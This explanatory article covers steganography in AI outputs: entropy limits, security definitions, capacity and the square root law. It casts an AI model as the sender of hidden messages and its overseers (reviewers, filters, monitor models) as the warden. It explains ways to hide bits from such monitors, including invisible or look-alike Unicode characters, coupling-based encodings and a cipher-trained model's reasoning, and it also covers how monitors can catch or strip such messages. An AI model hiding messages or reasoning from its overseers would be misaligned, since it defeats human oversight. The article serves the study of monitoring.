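# How much information AI systems can hide in code, structured data, prose, audio and images

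## Hidden messages, observers and what counts as undetectable

An AI system's output can carry a hidden message besides its apparent one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia. The chatbot can answer "The capital is Canberra" or "Canberra is the capital", and the question favours neither wording. If the chatbot and another reader have agreed in advance that the first wording means 0 and the second means 1, the answer also carries one bit, the amount of information in a yes or a no. The person who asked gets a correct answer either way and has no reason to suspect a hidden message.

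Steganography means hiding a message so that nobody else notices there is one, whereas encryption makes a message unreadable without hiding that it exists. Old methods include invisible ink and love letters in which the first letters of the sentences spell out a secret. Computers have added many more hiding places, such as the colour values of a picture or the samples of a sound file. The innocent-looking output is called the cover, and the hidden message, measured in bits, is called the payload.

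Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a new kind of sender of hidden messages. The people responsible for them monitor them largely by reading their output, so a payload that the reader cannot see escapes this monitoring. How much a model can hide depends a good deal on the output format, such as a JSON record (data laid out in named fields), a program, an essay, a sound file or an image. Formats that leave more free choices open have room for more hidden bits. The amount also depends on who inspects the output and what happens to it on the way, so a figure for hidden bits means little without those two details.

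### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described the standard scenario for studying hidden messages in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can write to each other only through the warden, who passes a letter on if he can read all of it and sees nothing wrong. In the version told in *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002), any sign of encryption or code sends both prisoners to solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in letters that the warden takes for ordinary ones.

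Simmons came to this problem through arms control. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban in which the host of a communication channel decrypts every message and confirms that it contains only the agreed content. The simplest way to cheat the host is a more elaborate version of the Canberra example, and uses two secret encryption keys instead of one. Each key turns the same message into a different string of bits, and both strings decrypt to the same message under the host's key. The host finds only what he expected, since the message itself contains nothing extra. The receiver encrypts the message again with both keys and learns one bit from which of the two strings arrived.

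He then found much larger hidden channels in digital signatures, the numbers that prove who sent a message. In two signature schemes of the time, a signed message took up about three times as many bits as the message alone. A third of those bits carried the message and another third protected against forgery. A sender who shared a secret with the receiver could use the remaining third for a payload as long as the open message. John Pollard broke the more practical scheme in the week after Simmons presented the work, but the idea remained sound. Even rigid formats can therefore hide data. Signatures in these schemes had to pass a mathematical check, but every message had an enormous number of valid signatures.

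In the AI version of the story, the AI system is the sender. The observer is whoever or whatever oversees it, such as a human reviewer, a filter that scans each output, or a second model instructed to flag anything odd. The receiver could be a human accomplice, another AI system that reads the output, or the sender itself a moment later. Many current models write out their working in a reasoning trace before they answer, and a model that hid something in the trace would be leaving a message for itself. This last case has no counterpart in the prison story, and the experiments in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) focus on it.

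A passive observer only inspects the output, while an active one may also alter it before it reaches anybody, even without suspecting a hidden message. The 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, describes postal censors doing both in the Second World War. They crossed out long strings of digits, prosecuted people whose mail looked suspicious, and in many cases deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case one contained a hidden message.

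Observers also differ in what they know. The cautious convention is to assume that the observer knows the whole method and lacks only a secret key that the sender and receiver share. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) follows this convention for language models, so the observer also knows the model and its settings. The Canberra code does badly by that standard because an observer who knows the rule can read the bit as easily as the receiver can, though he could not tell from a single answer whether the bit was intentional.

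### Tokens, sampling and entropy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. At each step it assigns every token a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly.

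Sampling matters here because it makes innocent outputs random. Ask the same question twice and the wording will often differ, and no reader can say of one particular wording that it ought to have been another. A sender can put a payload where the dice would otherwise go. Entropy, the average uncertainty of a choice in bits, measures the room for this. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

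H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

If the chatbot uses its two wordings equally often, each term is 0.5 × 1 and the entropy is 1 bit. If it writes "The capital is Canberra" nine times out of ten, the common wording contributes 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and the rare one 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, for a total of 0.47 bits. The agreement with the other reader would still deliver one bit per answer, because there are still two wordings. But a sender with as many 1s as 0s to send would use the rare wording half the time instead of one time in ten, and somebody might notice.

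Real text mixes a great many near-certain choices with a few open ones. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the model Qwen3-8B work through competition mathematics problems at temperature 1 and computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the tokens and above 0.672 at only a fifth. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, so 0.672 could mean either two thirds of a bit or nearly one bit. The open choices tended to fall on words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where the argument could go in different directions, while word endings, fragments of program code and pieces of mathematical expressions were nearly certain. These figures come from one fairly small model on one sort of task, but they suggest that the length of a text is a poor guide to how much choice went into it.

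An outside observer often cannot compute such numbers exactly. At the time of *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek reported probabilities for only the twenty most likely tokens at each step, and only along the sequence the model produced, so entropies calculated from them are probably slightly too low. A company that runs its own model is not limited to these partial probabilities.

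### Three strengths of "undetectable"

A message is undetectable if the observer cannot tell outputs that carry it from outputs with no hidden message. Researchers use "cannot" in at least three senses, which differ a lot in strength.

The strictest goes back to Christian Cachin, who in 1998 treated detection as a statistical test between two hypotheses. Let P_C be the probability distribution of innocent outputs and P_S the distribution of outputs with a payload. The relative entropy between them, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

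D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. Roughly, it is the average weight of evidence, in bits, that an innocent output provides for its own innocence. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, and Cachin calls a system with that property perfectly secure.

The 90/10 chatbot falls well short. Its innocent distribution is (0.9, 0.1), and a sender with equal numbers of 0s and 1s changes it to (0.5, 0.5). The relative entropy is 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. This is the one bit the sender hides in each choice minus the 0.47 bits of entropy the choice normally has, and the excess is evidence an observer can use to detect the message.

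What makes the measure so useful is that it limits every detector at once, including those that nobody has invented. However clever a detector is, it ends by turning an output into a verdict, and no processing of data can increase the relative entropy. If a detector accuses innocent outputs at a rate α and misses hidden messages at a rate β, then

α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D(P_C ‖ P_S).

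When D is zero, this bound forces α = 1 − β, which means that the detector flags hidden messages exactly as often as it flags innocent outputs and so does no better than chance. A detector that never flags an innocent output must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the messages, which is 93% when D is 0.1 bits and 50% when D is 1 bit. In the Canberra case, the obvious detector flags every "Canberra is the capital". It flags 10% of the innocent answers and 50% of the answers with hidden messages. These rates sit exactly on the bound, so no observer who sees only one answer can improve on both. An observer who sees more answers does better, because the relative entropies of independent outputs add up.

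When the chatbot already uses two wordings equally often, the relative entropy can reach zero. The sender scrambles the payload with the shared key so that its bits look like coin tosses, then uses those bits to choose the wording, so the chatbot still uses each wording half the time. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) puts the condition in practical terms for language models by requiring that an observer be unable to tell the hiding procedure from ordinary random sampling.

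Perfect security is always relative to a reference distribution. A method that copies a language model's distribution exactly has zero relative entropy by construction, even if the model writes prose that no person would write. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) objects, with some justification, that relative entropy alone misses much of the complexity of natural language. Whether this matters depends on what the observer expects. An overseer who knows that a machine wrote the text can compare it with the model's usual output, which is the right reference. But someone who believes he is reading letters from a person may become suspicious of a "perfectly secure" message because the prose seems unnatural, regardless of the payload.

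Hopper and colleagues relaxed "identical" to "indistinguishable by any feasible test" and defined this with a game. The warden first draws as many innocent outputs as he likes. He then gets a sealed box containing either the hiding procedure with a random key or an ordinary source of innocent outputs. He gives the box messages to hide. The hiding procedure returns outputs that contain them, while the ordinary source ignores them and returns innocent outputs of the same length. The warden then says which box he had. His advantage is the absolute difference between the probability that he says "hiding" when the box contains the hiding procedure and the probability that he says it when the box contains the ordinary source. The procedure is secure if no warden working within stated limits on time and queries has an advantage above a small stated number.

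These terms are generous to the warden, who knows the method and the distribution of innocent outputs and even picks the hidden messages. He doesn't have the key or unlimited computing time, and he isn't told which box he has. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure procedures still exist for any source with enough randomness, provided that one-way functions exist and the sender can draw samples from the innocent distribution at will. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and their existence is a standard assumption in cryptography.

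The sampling condition was the weak point in 2002, and the paper contains a warning about it. The innocent outputs might come from a person, who cannot return to the same point in a conversation and produce a fresh, independent continuation. Anyone running a language model can do this as often as they like, so machine-written text comes close to literally meeting the condition.

The game compares suspect AI outputs with innocent ones of the same length, a convention that *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* keeps. A method that turned two-sentence answers into two-page answers could therefore pass and still seem odd to any reader.

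The weakest sense of "undetectable" is empirical, meaning that no known detector does better than chance. A method with zero relative entropy also passes the warden's game, and a method that passes the game defeats every detector that is practical to run, but the reverse doesn't hold in either case. Later attacks also tend to overturn empirical claims. Hopper and colleagues reviewed methods for hiding data in pictures, video, sound and typeset text, found many clever schemes and many clever attacks on them, and thought the record left it unclear whether secure steganography was possible at all. Empirical results also depend on the number of outputs tested. On 100 outputs, half of them with a payload, a worthless detector will often score anywhere between 40% and 60%, and it takes about ten thousand to rule out an advantage of one percentage point. The empirical sense may still be the only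 one available when the model itself is under suspicion, because the two stricter senses need a distribution of innocent outputs and, as Anwar and colleagues point out, nobody in that situation has outputs they know to be innocent.

### Invisible characters and leaked keys

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's scripts, includes several characters that take up no room on the screen, such as the zero-width space. A sender can place these characters throughout a sentence to represent 0s and 1s without changing how the sentence looks. They still appear in the raw data, and *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) recommends a hex editor, a program that displays a file byte by byte, as one way to spot them.

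A message hidden in invisible characters is undetectable to a reviewer reading a screen, even by Cachin's standard. What she sees has the same distribution with or without the payload, so the relative entropy between the two cases is zero. A filter that reads bytes can detect the message. If innocent outputs never contain these characters and outputs with a payload always do, the two distributions don't overlap, the relative entropy is infinite, and a one-line test can tell them apart without error. The same formula gives both results because the two observers inspect different things, so a claim that a message is undetectable is incomplete unless it specifies what the observer can inspect.

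Innocent outputs sometimes contain unusual characters. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in April 2025 the education company Rumi reported narrow no-break spaces in long answers from OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini. These characters look like ordinary spaces, and people took them for a watermark, a hidden mark that an operator adds to show where a text came from. OpenAI called them a side effect of training. If that is right, a filter that flagged every unusual character would have wrongly flagged many innocent answers, and a sender who knew of the quirk could have hidden a payload among them.

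A leaked key can make a perfectly hidden message detectable. Consider a message of the fair-choice kind that is twenty English letters long, in the usual code of eight bits per letter. Without the key, no test beats guessing. An observer with the key can run the receiver's decoder on every output. Outputs with no hidden message decode to random bits. English letters in this code always begin with a 0, and twenty random groups of eight bits all do so only about once in a million tries, so the observer can almost certainly tell the message from random bits. The leak doesn't change the output, but Cachin's P_S is an average over all the keys the sender might have used, and an observer who knows the key faces a much narrower distribution.

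An overseer might be able to obtain the key to a model's hidden messages. Two human conspirators can pick a key at random and keep it to themselves, but if a model's private code consisted of habits from its training, the developer could investigate it by experimenting on a copy of the model. Anwar and colleagues found a hint of this. They trained GPT-4.1 further until it wrote its reasoning in a substitution cipher, then set other models to extract a secret from the result. The cipher was visible, so this was not steganography proper. The cipher-trained model had a smaller advantage over observers that also ran on GPT-4.1 than over observers that ran on the more advanced GPT-5. Models from the same family may share enough to read some of each other's code. Another explanation that Anwar and colleagues give is that stricter guardrails held GPT-5 back, so the evidence is weak, but it does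 count against the idea that a more capable observer always sees more.

### Four kinds of capacity

Capacity is the number of bits a sender can hide, and its definition varies with the definition of undetectability. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, argued that capacity depends on the detector as much as on the channel. They define secure capacity as the highest rate at which a sender can drive the chances of both detection and decoding error towards zero.

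One of their toy examples shows how the figures differ. The sender emits strings of four binary digits, and the detector flags any string with more 1s than 0s. Raw capacity, the number of bits available if nobody checks, is 4, because there are sixteen possible strings. Eleven of them pass the detector, so the undetectable capacity is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, against this rather naive observer. An observer who kept statistics over many strings might well reduce it. If an active observer, who is not in the original example, sorts the digits of every string before passing it on, the receiver can learn only how many 1s there were. Five different strings can then arrive if there is no detector, for a surviving capacity of 2.32 bits, and three if there is one, for 1.58 bits.

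In real systems, the capacity that survives a defence has to be measured, and the measurement is easy to get slightly wrong. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), which describes a checkpoint for everything an AI agent sends out, defines surviving capacity as the mutual information between the bit that goes in and the bit that the receiver reads after the defence has been applied. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A common shortcut is to estimate capacity from the receiver's accuracy alone. Suppose the defence has destroyed the channel and the receiver's program now outputs 0 every time. If 516 of 1,000 random test bits happen to be 0, its accuracy is 51.6%, and the shortcut gives a capacity of about 0.0007 bits for a channel that carries nothing. The error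 is tiny, but people who rely on the shortcut will rarely be able to report a channel as fully closed.

Unaided capacity is the number of bits that a model can hide by itself. The near-perfect methods for language models rely on a separate encoding program, which reads the model's probabilities and takes over the sampling. A model that only writes text does not control the sampling, and it has to work out any code while composing its answer. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) asked models in this position to hide and recover short messages. Such a model may be able to hide very little, even in a format with a large raw capacity.

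Output formats may rank differently depending on which of these capacities is measured, and the order reverses even for the short answer about Canberra. Nemecek and colleagues calculated how much a sender can hide in text by adding invisible characters and by replacing visible ones with look-alikes, such as the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same in most fonts. A character with k interchangeable forms carries log₂ k bits. In ordinary English, replacements provide an average of 4.78 bits per character and invisible insertions 2.30, for a total of 7.09 (the difference is due to rounding). At that rate, the 23 characters of "The capital is Canberra" can hide about 160 bits, while the choice between the two wordings carries only one.

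Copying and pasting through software that drops zero-width characters removes the 2.30 bits. If the sender uses only look-alikes that Unicode's security standard allows in identifiers such as user names, 1.42 of the 4.78 bits remain. If the overseer converts every character to a canonical form, with one permitted version of each, neither zero-width characters nor look-alikes can carry any of the 160 bits. The wording still carries its one bit until someone rephrases the sentence.

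The comparison between languages also depends on how the text is processed. In raw capacity, English has 7.09 bits per character and Khmer 2.14, mostly because Unicode contains many duplicates of Latin letters and few of Khmer ones. Ordinary copy-paste widens the differences between languages. After it, a detector that has the key and the original text needs about 2 characters of English or Persian to recognise a watermark of this type, and about 93 of Lao. The full canonical fold reduces capacity to zero in all forty language varieties that Nemecek and colleagues measured.

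## How many bits can be hidden: the entropy limit and the square root law

The number of bits a sender can hide without detection grows in proportion to the size of the cover if the method is perfectly secure, but appears to grow only with the square root of that size if the method is imperfect (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009, *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*). For example, if a sender can safely hide 10 bits in a one-page letter, a hundred pages would hold 1,000 bits with a perfectly secure method and about 100 bits with an imperfect one.

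The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the sender. The gap between them becomes very large for a system that produces a lot of output. In an example worked out below, a million short answers can hide about 280 bits under one law and about 469,000 under the other.

### Entropy as the ceiling

A language model might reach a point where only four tokens can come next: A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4, and C and D with 1/8 each. The software could choose among them by tossing a fair coin with sides marked 0 and 1. If the first toss is 0, it writes A. Otherwise it tosses again and writes B if the second toss is 0. If both tosses are 1, a third toss decides between C and D.

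A sender can use payload bits instead of the coin tosses:

| Token | Probability | Payload bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 |

If the model faces the same choice four times in a row, the payload 011010111 comes out as A, C, B, D. A receiver with the same table can turn the tokens back into bits. With a scrambled payload, A still appears half the time, B a quarter of the time, and so on, so the relative entropy is zero. The average payload per token is

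1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits,

which is exactly the entropy of the choice.

Four tokens could also stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, which would give 2 bits per token. Each token would then appear a quarter of the time, and the relative entropy would be 0.25 bits per token, which is also how far the payload exceeds the entropy. Over 40 tokens, the relative entropy adds up to 10 bits. Under the bound in the previous section, a detector that never flags innocent text could then miss as few as one message in a thousand.

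No encoding scheme can exceed the entropy limit, because the receiver has to work out the payload from the output, so the payload cannot contain more information than the output does. Under perfect security, the output has the same distribution as an innocent one, and therefore the same entropy.

Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008), proved that a sender can approach this ceiling. They assumed that the cover is a series of independent symbols from a known distribution. If the sender can choose the cover freely and the observer doesn't alter what is sent, the capacity per symbol is the entropy H(S) of that distribution. The rates of earlier perfectly secure schemes fell to zero as the cover grew.

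They also treated a sender who must start from a given cover and can change it only by a limited amount. The output X must have the same distribution as the original S. The capacity is then the largest achievable value of H(X|S), the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has seen S. If the cover is a string of fair coin tosses and the sender may reverse 11% of them, the capacity is half a bit per toss, so a thousand tosses can hide about 500 bits and a million about 500,000. The capacity is lower if the observer also alters the output.

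A sender who can draw innocent outputs but cannot compute their probabilities can still hide a payload. Sender and receiver agree on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of bits, and the sender draws texts until one hashes to the payload. This takes about 2^k draws for k bits, or roughly a million for 20 bits. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, concludes that the payload would have to be very small. Hopper and colleagues built their provably secure procedures on this kind of sampling. Hiding one bit in each sentence takes far fewer draws, about two per sentence. The total payload then grows in proportion to the number of sentences, although it stays far below their entropy.

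### Minimum entropy coupling

In the four-token example, the encoding matches the model's probabilities exactly because each one is a power of one half. Suppose the model writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Using A for 0 and B for 1 would make the tokens equally common. The resulting relative entropy is only 0.029 bits per token, but it adds up to 2.9 bits over a hundred tokens.

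The sender can avoid this by adding some randomness of its own. When the payload bit is 0, it always writes A. When the bit is 1, it writes B four times out of five and A otherwise. The joint probabilities are:

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Payload bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The bottom row matches the model's own probabilities, so the observer sees nothing unusual. A receiver who sees B knows that the bit was 1, but one who sees A knows only that 0 is five times as likely as 1. On average, the receiver learns 0.61 bits about the payload from each token.

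A table like this is a coupling, a joint distribution whose row and column totals are fixed in advance. Many couplings have the same totals. If the sender ignored the payload and sampled normally, that would also be a coupling, but the receiver would learn nothing from it. The information that the output Y provides about the payload X is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

The fixed totals determine H(X) and H(Y), so the sender conveys the most information by minimizing the joint entropy H(X,Y). Schroeder de Witt and colleagues connected this problem to steganography in 2023. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states the two central theorems. The first is that an encoding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. The second is that the most informative perfectly secure procedures are exactly those that come from a minimum entropy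 coupling.

The 0.61 bits in the example fall well short of the 0.97 available because a single payload bit fits the 60/40 split badly. Coupling two payload bits to the same token raises the figure to 0.73, and coupling three raises it to 0.88. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' algorithm couples a fixed-length message to one token after another. After each token, sender and receiver update how likely each possible message is, and the next coupling uses the uncertainty that remains. This construction provides both secrecy and efficiency, but *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* notes that the method makes some decoding errors and needs a lot of computation over a full vocabulary.

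Finding the exact minimum joint entropy is strongly NP-hard, according to *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025), so no known algorithm solves large cases quickly. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) reports that the best approximations come within one bit of the minimum. One bit is a loose guarantee for language models, because many of their tokens are nearly certain.

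Faster methods can be perfectly secure and still waste capacity. One by Ding and colleagues picks tokens with evenly spaced random numbers and hides n bits only when 2^n of those numbers point to different tokens. *Shifting-Merging* (2025) reports that this method's rate tends towards the minimum entropy, which is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the most likely token. That would be 1 bit instead of 1.75 in the four-token example, and 0.15 bits instead of 0.47 for the chatbot that writes "The capital is Canberra" nine times out of ten.

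### Why imperfect methods hide only about √n bits

The usual way to hide data in a photograph is to slightly change some pixel values in an existing picture, called the cover. Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, so the changes are bound to disturb some statistic. The cryptographer Ross Anderson suspected in 1996 that the safe rate of such changes falls as the cover grows, because a larger cover gives the observer a better estimate of what is normal.

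A simplified cover shows why the square root appears. Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, takes n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. The sender overwrites a fraction d of them with payload bits that are 1 with probability q. Each bit of the output is then 1 with probability p + dδ, where δ = q − p. With natural logarithms, the relative entropy for one bit is

−p ln(1 + dδ/p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − dδ/(1 − p)) ≈ d²δ² / [2p(1 − p)].

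The terms proportional to d cancel, because the 0s lose exactly as much probability as the 1s gain. The leading term is therefore proportional to d². The cover bits are independent, so the evidence from all n of them adds up:

D ≈ n d² δ² / [2p(1 − p)],

divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits. To keep D constant while n grows, the sender has to shrink d like 1/√n. The number of overwritten positions is nd, which then grows like √n.

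Suppose 60% of the cover bits are 1s and the scrambled payload has equal numbers of 1s and 0s. Overwriting 5% of 10,000 bits hides 500 bits and gives a relative entropy of 0.75 bits. A detector that never flags an innocent cover must then miss at least 59% of the messages. In a cover of 40,000 bits, overwriting 5% would raise the relative entropy to 3 bits and lower the minimum miss rate to 12%. To stay at 0.75 bits, the sender can overwrite only 2.5% of the larger cover, so a cover four times as large hides only twice as many bits, 1,000 instead of 500.

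The observer can detect hidden data well here just by counting 1s. An innocent cover of 10,000 bits has about 6,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 49. Overwriting 5% of the bits lowers the expected count by 50, which is easy to mistake for chance. In a cover of a million bits, the same 5% lowers the expected count by 5,000, while the standard deviation is only 490. The shift grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. Filler proves that, for this kind of cover, a counting detector becomes arbitrarily accurate as n grows if d shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. If d shrinks faster than that, every detector's accuracy approaches that of guessing.

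Better coding increases the safe payload by a logarithmic factor. Overwriting 500 positions with random bits changes only about 250 of them, since about half the new bits match the old ones. The choice of which 250 of the 10,000 positions to change could carry up to about 1,690 bits. Codes exist that let the receiver read such a message without the original cover. The safe payload then grows like √n log n, so the cover of 40,000 bits hides about 2.3 times as much as the cover of 10,000. The number of bits per cover element still falls towards zero.

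Real pixels resemble their neighbours, so they are far from independent. Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the proof to Markov chains, in which each element depends on the one before it. Their proof assumes the sender changes each element independently of the others, by the same rule everywhere. Modern methods make more of their changes in busy parts of a picture, where they are harder to notice, so the case for the law with these methods rests more on experiments.

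Experiments support the square root law fairly well. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested it on individual images with the hiding methods of the time. For one JPEG method, Filler held the detector's error fixed and plotted the largest payload against the size of the cover. The payload grew as the cover size to the power of 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the error level. The square root law predicts 0.5, and proportional growth would give 1.

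Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, repeated the work with an adaptive hiding method and newer detectors. She used 9,539 pictures from one camera and 10,000 from seven cameras, cropped to several sizes. With a fixed payload, larger pictures were harder to distinguish from pictures with nothing hidden in them. With a payload proportional to the number of pixels, N, larger pictures were easier to distinguish. Payloads proportional to √N kept the detector's accuracy roughly constant, and payloads proportional to √N log N kept it even closer to constant. The evidence for the logarithmic factor is weaker than the evidence for the square root law overall, because she ran the detector only once for each combination of size and payload and excluded the smallest pictures as outliers.

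The constant in front of the square root varies a good deal between image sets. In Vlasov's single-camera set, the detector's error was 22% when pictures of 1056 × 792 pixels each hid 36,223 bits, or 39.6 bits per square root of the pixel count. In the other set, the error was similar, 20%, at 26.6 bits per square root of the pixel count. Comparing the two sets by bits per pixel would be misleading, because that figure changes with picture size even when the method and the risk stay the same.

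### What separates the two laws

In the formula for D, δ is zero if q equals p, so the observer gets no evidence however many bits the sender overwrites. The linear law therefore applies when the hiding method leaves the distribution of the cover exactly as it was, and the square root law applies when the method changes that distribution, even slightly, in a way the observer can test for.

The chatbot with the 90/10 split shows the difference on a single cover. One sender picks a small fraction of the answers and lets fair payload bits choose their wording, keeping the total relative entropy at 0.1 bits. Another sender encodes the payload so that the wordings keep their 90/10 split. The table gives the approximate payloads in bits, with the entropy ceiling for the second sender:

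| Number of answers | Fair bits in a few answers | 90/10 split preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 4,690 |
| 1,000,000 | 280 | 469,000 |

Also encoding information in the choice of answers could raise the 280 bits to about 2,000, which is still less than 0.5% of the ceiling.

A sender can edit an existing cover without being subject to the square root law. In the example with 60% 1s, the sender could divide the cover into pairs of bits and leave 00 and 11 alone. The pairs 01 and 10 are equally likely whatever the proportion of 1s, so the sender can replace either with 01 to hide a 0 or 10 to hide a 1 without changing the distribution. About 48% of pairs are 01 or 10, so 10,000 cover bits can hide around 2,400 payload bits with no risk of detection. Simple overwriting hides 500, with some risk.

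The sender in this example doesn't need to know p, only that the cover bits are independent and all have the same distribution. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a perfectly secure scheme for sources with memory, and requires only an upper limit on how far back the memory goes. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2010 result by Craver and Yu in which a sender escapes the square root law by carefully selecting which parts of the cover to overwrite. So full knowledge of the distribution is sufficient for the linear law but not strictly necessary, although the sender does need some regularity that holds exactly.

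Nobody has found a reliable way to alter photographs while exactly preserving their statistics. Even swapping two neighbouring pixels can break up an edge or a smooth patch of sky. Filler shows that common methods achieve exact preservation only under strict conditions. Replacing the lowest bit of pixel values is perfectly secure only if the pixels are independent and each even value is as common as the odd value just above it. The JPEG method F5 always moves values towards zero, so it preserves the statistics only of a cover made entirely of zeros, which has no room for a message.

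A language model that samples its own output is in a much better position, because its probabilities define what an innocent output is. Wang and Moulin considered a sender who generates covers from scratch, but thought building a large code that way was highly impractical because realistic covers have such complicated distributions. A language model handles the complicated distribution one token at a time. An encoding program that takes over the sampling can therefore hide a number of bits that grows linearly with the length of the text, up to the text's entropy.

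For an overseer, how a system produced its output matters at least as much as whether the output is text or an image, because the limit on hidden bits depends on whether the system knows the cover's distribution. A model that hides bits by swapping synonyms in somebody else's email is making small changes to a cover whose distribution it doesn't know, as a sender does when altering a photograph. An image generator that draws a new picture from its own distribution could in principle fall under the linear law instead of the square root law.

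### Objections to the linear law in practice

Researchers disagree about whether the square root law or the linear results are more realistic. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, thought that the square root law should be treated with caution because its proofs covered a fairly restrictive class of methods. They traced its conflict with the linear results to a disagreement over which methods are "realistic". Filler took the law seriously for digital media, because sender and observer both have to work from finite samples, and their estimates will almost surely differ from the true distribution. He seems right about photographs. For text that a model samples itself, the linear assumption is more realistic, provided that the observer expects machine-written text.

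The match must be exact because small errors add up over many tokens. Suppose an encoding program rounds the model's probabilities, which adds a millionth of a bit of relative entropy per token. A single answer would be safe, but the evidence reaches 1 bit after a million tokens and 10 bits after ten million. Cachin once proposed calling a system perfectly secure if the relative entropy per symbol tends to zero. Wang and Moulin objected that the total could still grow without limit, in which case the observer would eventually detect the message almost every time.

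All of this assumes that the observer combines evidence across outputs, but many observers don't. Harmsen and Pearlman noted that detectors typically examined each emailed image separately rather than the whole sequence. A sender facing such a detector can hide the same small payload in every output indefinitely, and the detector will do only slightly better than chance on each one. Pooling evidence is hard, and in 2010 Ker wrote that nobody yet had good strategies for it.

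An observer also needs to know what output looks like when nothing is hidden in it. Che and colleagues studied hidden transmissions over a noisy line and found that the safe payload grows like √n when everyone knows the noise level, but in proportion to n when the noise level is sufficiently uncertain. Sobers and colleagues describe how the observer can restore the square root limit by measuring the noise when nothing is being sent, as long as the noise level stays the same. For an AI system, logs of outputs with no hidden messages would serve the same purpose. Without such logs, even an imperfect method might hide more than the square root law suggests.

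Sender and receiver must usually also share a key, which has to be long if the observer has unlimited computing power. Wang and Moulin's general construction secretly reorders the symbols, and specifying the order of 1,000 symbols takes about 8,530 bits, several times the payload if the symbols are coin tosses. Under the square root law, telling the receiver which 500 of 10,000 positions to read, and in what order, takes about 6,600 bits. Ker showed that a key shorter than this can work, but its length must grow at least in proportion to the payload, or an observer can eventually detect the message with near certainty. The need for a long key is much less of an obstacle against realistic observers, because standard cryptography can stretch a short key into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from random bits.

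The most awkward requirement for language models is that the sender and receiver must compute the same probabilities. In the four-token example, a receiver whose table had B and C swapped would read 110 where the sender had written 10, and every later bit would shift by one place. To rebuild the table at each step, the receiver needs the same model, settings and preceding text, including any prompt the sender used. Small differences in arithmetic between two computers can change a borderline choice. The receiver must also divide the text into the same tokens, which can fail because a model can sometimes produce the same word either as one token or as several. Hashing-based methods avoid most of these problems because the receiver needs only the text and the key, but they hide fewer bits.

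## Code, proofs and structured data

A formal format has rules that a computer can check. A JSON parser rejects a record with a missing bracket, and a compiler rejects a program with a misspelt command. These rules exclude almost every string of characters but leave many ways to write the same content. A record can give a customer's age before or after her name, and a program can call the same number "total" or "amount". Counting these alternatives gives the raw capacity. The undetectable capacity depends on how evenly the system normally spreads its output over the alternatives, and in formal formats it can be a tiny fraction of the raw capacity.

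### Ten keys in any order

A JSON record pairs keys, such as "name" and "age", with values. The JSON standard treats the pairs as unordered, and most software looks up each value by its key, so the order makes no difference to it. Ten keys can come in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, which gives a raw capacity of

log₂(10!) = 21.8 bits.

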